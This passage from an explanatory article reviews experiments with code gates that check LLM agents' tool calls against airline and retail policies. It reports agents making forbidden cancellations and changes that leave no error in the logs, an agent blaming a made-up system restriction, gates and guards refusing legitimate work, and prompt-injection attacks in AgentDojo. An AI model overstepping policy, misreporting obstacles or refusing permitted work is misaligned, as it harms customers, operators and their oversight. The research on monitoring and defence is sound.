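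Such a rule can still matter a great deal. Baracaldo links flattery by chatbots to cases in which users became delusional and endangered themselves or others, so she thinks it needs control as much as a database does. Developers have no hard mechanism for this, but they can use soft ones such as activation steering, which adjusts the numbers inside a model while it runs to make some kinds of answer less likely. Steering offers no guarantee, so it makes sense to measure how often it fails and keep improving it.

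Many rules have a strict part and a fuzzy part. For example, a program that protects private information can reliably find anything formatted like an American social security number, but finding a sentence that identifies somebody by their job and street takes a looser method. Baracaldo recommends using both methods. The strict part then doesn't depend on the model's judgment, and the model handles only what the program cannot define.

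A strict rule can also be wrong for a situation its author did not foresee. Hospitals handle this with "break-the-glass" rules that let an emergency doctor open the records of another doctor's patient. The exception is itself a strict rule that somebody had to think of in advance. Baracaldo gives a harder case, an agent that may not send emails but must alert an emergency contact if its user is at risk of self-harm. She knows of no method that guarantees the right result when the strict ban on emails conflicts with the fuzzy judgment about self-harm.

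## Experiments with gates between language models and their tools

A permission that excluded deletion would have protected PocketOS's database. But many other rules depend on the details of each case. An airline's agent has to be able to cancel some reservations but not others, and permission to use the cancellation tool covers both. A short program can distinguish them by looking up the reservation. Such a program is a gate, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses a proposed tool call before it runs. Several groups have measured how gates affect an agent's rule violations and its ordinary work, mostly in simulated customer service.

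### An airline whose tools never refuse

The public benchmark τ²-bench includes 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model acts as an agent serving a customer played by a second language model. The agent receives the airline's written policy and tools for looking up, booking, changing and cancelling reservations. After each conversation, the benchmark checks whether the airline's database ended up in the right state.

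The tools carry out any well-formed call. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that the reservation exists and then marks it as cancelled. The policy is stricter. The agent may not cancel a reservation if the customer has already flown part of it ($f$). Otherwise, at least one of four grounds must hold: the customer booked within the last 24 hours ($r$), the airline cancelled the flight ($a$), it is a business-class ticket ($b$), or the customer's travel insurance covers the reason ($i$). As a predicate, the rule is

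$$\text{cancel} \rightarrow \neg f \wedge (r \vee a \vee b \vee i).$$

In the benchmark, this rule exists only as text that the model is supposed to follow. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added gates that check such rules in code. They define a gate as a function

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}.$$

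Their gates are short Python functions that call no model and change nothing in the database. Like Cedar's gateway, they cover only the calls that pass through them.

### One forbidden cancellation

Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket three days ago, without insurance, and now wants to cancel it. Without a gate, the conversation might go like this:

1. The customer asks for a cancellation and claims to have booked this morning.
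2. The agent looks up the reservation but relies on what the customer said.
3. The agent calls the cancellation tool with the reservation number.
4. The tool finds the reservation, cancels it and reports success.
5. The agent tells the customer that the reservation is cancelled.

The airline has now given up money it was entitled to keep, and nothing in the log looks like an error.

With a gate, the first three steps are the same. Before the tool runs, the gate checks the reservation, finds that $r$, $a$, $b$ and $i$ are all false, and rejects the call, so the reservation doesn't change. Instead of the tool's result, the agent receives the reason for the rejection, which it can pass on to the customer.

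One of the benchmark's tasks involves this kind of deception. Gated agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without gates did so in at most 1 of 16. Reddy and colleagues argue that a more forceful prompt could not have helped, because the customer had misled the model about the facts, not the rule. That seems too strong, since the agent could also have read the booking date, and they did not test such a prompt.

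### What four gates changed

Reddy and colleagues first ran gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model from OpenAI, five times on each task. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong although no tool had raised an error, so an operator watching for error messages would miss them.

They then added four gates. One checks cancellations, one checks baggage charges, one refuses any change to the number of passengers, and one refuses changes to a record that the agent has not read. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. When they repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the improvement was not due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it would complete five times out of five rising from 8% to 26%.

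Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by 5 percentage points, which may be due to chance.

The gates repaired only a fraction of the silent failures. Without them, 176 of the 250 runs failed, about 137 of them (78%) silently, but the gates added a net 31 successes. A silent failure can also be a permitted change with the wrong details or a step the agent forgot, and these gates check for neither. An agent may also find no permitted way to continue after a rejection. On one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times.

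With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The gates rejected calls in 43 of the 250 runs, compared with 83 for gpt-4o-mini, so the newer model apparently still attempted forbidden changes, but less often.

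An audit of the gates found that some rejections were mistakes. It counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's own solution to the task does not make the rejected call.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| baggage charges | 42 | 2 (5%) |

Like the cancellation gate, the baggage gate always returned the same decision for the same call and records, but 95% of its rejections were wrong because its predicate did not match the policy. Only the cancellation gate clearly helped. Removing it lowered the success rate, while removing any of the other three raised it by 3 or 4 points, though differences this small may be due to chance.

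Gates are useful only where the tools don't already check the rule. In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools reject many forbidden calls, such as cancelling an order that is no longer pending. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 57.8% with gates and 62.5% without them. The difference could be due to chance, and it came largely from a coding error in a gate. Reddy and colleagues recommend building the rule into the tool where possible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay.

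The researchers looked for another independent benchmark that met all their conditions and found none, so their positive result rests on one simulated airline. The closest candidate had permissive tools, but its tasks rarely led agents to break a rule. The researchers also used the same 50 tasks to write the gates and to test them, so new tasks would be a fairer test.

### What happens when a gate crashes

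Reddy and colleagues write that a gate guarantees, in every single run, that a known forbidden change is blocked whenever the rule applies. But their gates are fail-open. If a gate's code stops with an error, the surrounding program records the error and lets the call go ahead. Even if the predicate is right, the most they can claim is

$$\text{call forbidden} \wedge \text{gate does not crash} \rightarrow \text{call refused}.$$

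Suppose that reservations imported from an older system have no booking time. A gate that subtracts the booking time from the current time would crash on all of them, and the tool would then cancel any of these reservations on request. This is a systematic failure in the sense of IEC 61508, so the low crash rate on ordinary reservations would be a poor guide to it. Reddy and colleagues do not report how often their gates crashed, and the gates may well never have crashed on the 50 prepared tasks.

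They chose this fail-open design so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate calls, which is sensible in an experiment that measures how many tasks succeed. An airline could do the opposite, because it usually has a safe fallback, which is to leave the reservation unchanged and pass the customer to a human. The F-16's collision avoidance is also fail-open, but a trained pilot can still act if it fails, whereas a crashed gate leaves only the model that has just proposed the forbidden call.

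### Gates compiled from a written policy

Reddy and colleagues wrote their four gates by hand. A company with hundreds of rules would want help, and a language model can draft rules quickly. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. A program splits the written policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It may use only conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy". It does this five times.
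3. A program compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and their arguments. It repairs or discards defective rules and keeps those that a majority of the five drafts share.
4. The surviving rules go into a gate, which calls no model while the agent works.

The gate takes its facts from tool results and the customer's messages. It ignores anything the agent claims, such as a claim that the customer has agreed.

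#### The login rule that blocked logging in

The retail policy tells the agent to start the conversation by identifying the customer, looking up their account with either their email or their name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. This also blocked the two lookups that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any tool. Exempting those two lookups fixed the rule.

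A human reader would hardly notice the problem, because everyone understands that a login rule doesn't apply to logging in. A gate applies the rule as written. Yu and colleagues counted this and four other structural defects:

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | no login before login | 0 | 4 |
| It demands confirmation for merely reading data | the customer must approve a flight-status lookup | 5 | 0 |
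| It depends on an argument the tool doesn't have | the insurance clause attached to flight changes | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can ever satisfy it | login required where no login tool exists | 5 | 0 |
| It covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | a clause that names no action | 11 | 2 |
| All defects | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

A separate test with all the checks switched off produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Of these, 8 airline rules and 3 retail rules could not work.

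These checks are still needed with a stronger model. Yu and colleagues also drafted the airline rules with a leading commercial model, and it made two of the same kinds of error. One of its rules required airline customers to log in, which they have no way to do, so it would have refused every call.

Some rules are well formed but wrong. One clause for a telephone company's agent required it to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send one. The rule named real tools and a valid condition, so it passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

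Mathematical proof may not catch a reversal like this either. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a program verifier to prove that policy code meets a set of formal conditions. A language model drafts both the code and the conditions, so the same misreading could enter both and the proof would still succeed. Another model call then fills in the code's inputs while the agent works, so the proven code may also run on false inputs.

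#### Violations before and after

To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, and applied them to every call that changed something. The agent was gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open model.

| | Changes made | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline, gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
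| Retail, gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

The starting violation rates depend on how one reads the policy's requirement that the customer give an explicit "yes" before any change. Yu and colleagues count one "yes" for one change. If a "yes" covers everything the agent has just listed, the airline rate starts at 36.8% and falls to 2.6%, and the retail rate starts at 13.6% and falls to 5.3%. More than four in ten of the original airline violations therefore depend on the stricter reading, but the reduction is large on either reading.

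On the airline tasks the gated agent made a third as many changes, because the gate refused 226 attempts. A gate that refused everything would also have a violation rate of zero, so the success rate matters too. It rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on the airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% on the retail tasks. Either change could be due to chance, though the airline gain is statistically significant when Yu and colleagues count only tasks the agent completes two, three or four times in a row. With a second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, the same airline rules cut the violation rate from 86.9% to 7.1% and raised the success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%.

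#### Why violations remained

The remaining violations were nearly all calls that no compiled rule covered. The three airline violations broke a clause on baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the 40 violations broke either a clause on where refunds may go or one on exchanging an item for the same item, and another five broke a requirement to look up the order first. None of these three retail requirements had a compiled rule. Another 13 were changes to a customer's home address, which the confirmation rule didn't cover, although it did cover changes to orders. The gate let the last call through even though its rules block the same call on replay, and Yu and colleagues don't explain why.

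Unlike the failure rate of a relay, the 6.9% depends on what customers ask for, because the gate lets through nearly every improper address change and stops nearly every unconfirmed cancellation. The rate would rise if twice as many people moved house. The gaps are also easy to close once somebody has found them. Adding the address tool to the confirmation rule would fix most of those 14 cases at once, whereas nobody can correct a model's occasional lapses by editing a rule.

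Missing information can also let calls through. NOMOS has two kinds of rule. A precondition blocks a call until a fact is established, while a prohibition blocks a call only when a fact is known to hold, so a missing fact lets the call through. The compiler favours preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation, but nine of the ten airline rules are prohibitions, so most of the rules don't block calls when the relevant facts are missing. The one precondition, on confirmation, accounted for 61% of the refusals.

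Corners, the company behind NOMOS, has not released its code. It has published the rules, the policies it wrote and its measurements, so outsiders can inspect what the gate enforced but cannot run it.

### Deterministic and wrong

The airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." It also lets customers change the cabin without changing flights, even in basic economy. NOMOS compiled the quoted sentence into a rule that blocks every call to the tool for changing flights, which also handles cabin upgrades. In an audited sample, all 15 calls blocked by this rule were attempts to change only the cabin, and the policy allowed at least four of them.

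The hand-written rules contained the same mistake. When Yu and colleagues compared the two sets on recorded airline conversations, the hand-written rules agreed with all 228 refusals by the compiled ones. This agreement does not strongly confirm that the refusals were correct, because two rule sets with a shared misreading will agree on it every time. Airbus's two software teams, which worked from one specification, had the same problem.

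In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested fixed rules for deciding whether an agent should be allowed to use a third-party tool at all. They collected 16 tools, 8 harmless and 8 with hidden malicious behaviour. ToolGuardian gathers facts about each tool from its description, its behaviour in trial runs and its source code, then applies a set of logical rules to decide whether to allow it.

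With all of this evidence, the rules rejected two of the eight harmless tools and admitted one of the eight malicious ones with restrictions. A language model that received the same facts got the same totals. Without the source code, the rules rejected no harmless tools but failed to reject two malicious ones. With so few tools, a difference of one or two means little.

One of the harmless tools the rules rejected was for system administration. It can start other programs, execute code and capture the screen, as malicious tools can. The rules would reject it every time, because the facts they use don't distinguish an administrator's tool from a spy's. Their advantage over the language model here was that an engineer can find and change the rule that caused the rejection, not that they were more accurate.

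### The cost in refused work

A confirmation rule can block an action even when everyone agrees it should happen. In one NOMOS run, a customer approved a booking, but the agent submitted it with a formatting error and the tool rejected it. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's approval. Asking the customer again would have solved the problem, but the agent blamed a system restriction and passed the customer to a human.

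The drawbacks are much greater when a gate has to guard against deliberate manipulation. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents against text from outsiders meant to divert them from the user's task. Most of the NOMOS rules for AgentDojo allow a payment, message or other change only if the user has named its target, though payments may also go to anyone in the account's history.

| Setting | Attacks that succeed, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the gate |
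|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The zero for banking leaves out 2.8% of the attacked runs, in which the agent paid somebody already in the account's history.

In banking, users mostly name the person they want to pay, so the rule rarely blocks a legitimate payment. It does refuse to pay a bill when the account number appears only in the bill. In Slack, ordinary tasks often involve targets that the user never named. If a user asks for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link it found in a message. An attack also relies on the agent acting on something it found in a message, so the rule cannot stop the attack without also blocking the task. A company would be unlikely to install a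 gate that blocks most of its agent's work, even if the gate were very secure.

These results are weaker evidence than the airline and retail results. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, and they designed parts of the system with these tests in mind.

FORGE, the monitor that tracks which documents may have influenced an action, has a similar trade-off on the same benchmark. Palumbo and colleagues report that it reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, while completed harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy reduced successful attacks by only another 0.3 points, to 0.6%, but cut completed harmless tasks by almost half, to 33.2%.

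### Selected tasks and full benchmarks

The most striking figure for FORGE comes from six selected τ²-bench tasks. According to Yu and colleagues, agents passed 52 of 90 trials without it and 88 of 90 with it. The current version of the FORGE paper has results for all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, with three leading models of early 2026, and these are much more modest:

| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
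|---|---|---|
| Six selected tasks | 58% | 98% |
| All airline tasks | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| All retail tasks | 86.3% | 87.4% |

A gate can help most on tasks that tempt an agent to break a rule. Reddy and colleagues' gates added 30 points on eight tasks chosen for such failures, compared with 12.4 on the whole airline benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is a better estimate of a gate's effect on mixed traffic, assuming the benchmark resembles that traffic.

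The FORGE results also include the closest thing to a replication of Reddy and colleagues' result for gpt-5.2. Palumbo and colleagues used different rules and a different simulated customer, and the same model's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, which makes a real effect more likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of the three models without FORGE, went from 82.5% to 81.0%, a difference well within chance. A gate adds little to the average score of a model that seldom breaks the rules, though it still matters when the model does break one. Nobody has published this kind of airline test for the newest models, and their gain in success may be smaller.

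Gates add little delay. FORGE typically takes less than a millisecond per decision, and average running time on the customer-service tasks rose by less than 7%.

### Prompts and model-based guards

The airline experiments compare agents that only have a policy in their prompt with agents that also have a gate. *AgentPolicyForge* tests the alternatives to a gate. Its ten families of rules include limits on amounts, access only to one's own records, and approval by two people. With the policy in its prompt, its agent, Claude Sonnet 5, still made violating calls in 13% to 15% of threat episodes and also refused about 9% of harmless requests.

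Off-the-shelf models used as outside guards missed violations at similar rates. Training a guard on examples like the benchmark's lowered the miss rate to about 8%, and that guard blocked 6% to 7.5% of harmless episodes. Phi-4, a guard without this training, blocked around 30% of harmless episodes and still missed 15% to 17% of the threats.

Every violation in this benchmark uses a tool that the policy permits, so a list of permitted tools would stop none of them. If a policy allows transfers only up to $500, for example, a gate that reads the amount would stop a larger transfer. The test set includes only cases that an executable rule check could settle, at least from records made after the call, so gates written as code might have caught nearly every violation. *AgentPolicyForge* does not compare its guards with such gates. Its developers train guards for policies that exist only as prose,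 and they agree that complete executable checks can be used directly where they exist.

In NOMOS, Yu and colleagues replaced the gate with a language model that read the whole conversation before every change. With a strong model, task success did not differ significantly from the gate's, but conversations took 74% longer. With a model small enough to run on the company's own computers, the agent was clearly less consistent than with the gate.

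In all five studies, the developers tested their own systems, mostly in papers that no journal has reviewed. Nobody has yet compared the systems on the same tasks and models.

### Facts that are not in the database

One ground for cancelling a flight is that insurance covers the customer's reason. The database records whether the customer has insurance but not why they want to cancel, so the only evidence of the reason is what the customer says.

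FORGE's airline rules deal with this by extracting the stated reason from the conversation. A gate can then refuse a customer who has changed their mind and allow one who reports being ill. But it cannot verify the illness, so a customer who has learned which reasons are covered will get through every time. The gate enforces only that the customer has given a covered reason, whereas the airline's rule requires the reason to be true. A human agent faces the same difficulty. If this difference matters to the airline, it could ask for a doctor's note and have someone record its arrival, and the gate could then check that record.

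FORGE's guarantee, too, holds only if the facts FORGE receives are accurate. Palumbo and colleagues do not guarantee that a policy translated from ordinary language keeps its original meaning.

Many clauses never reach that stage. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. The requirements in the other sections stay in the prompt, along with the fuzzy rules that no predicate can express. For these, the airline still depends on how the model tends to behave.
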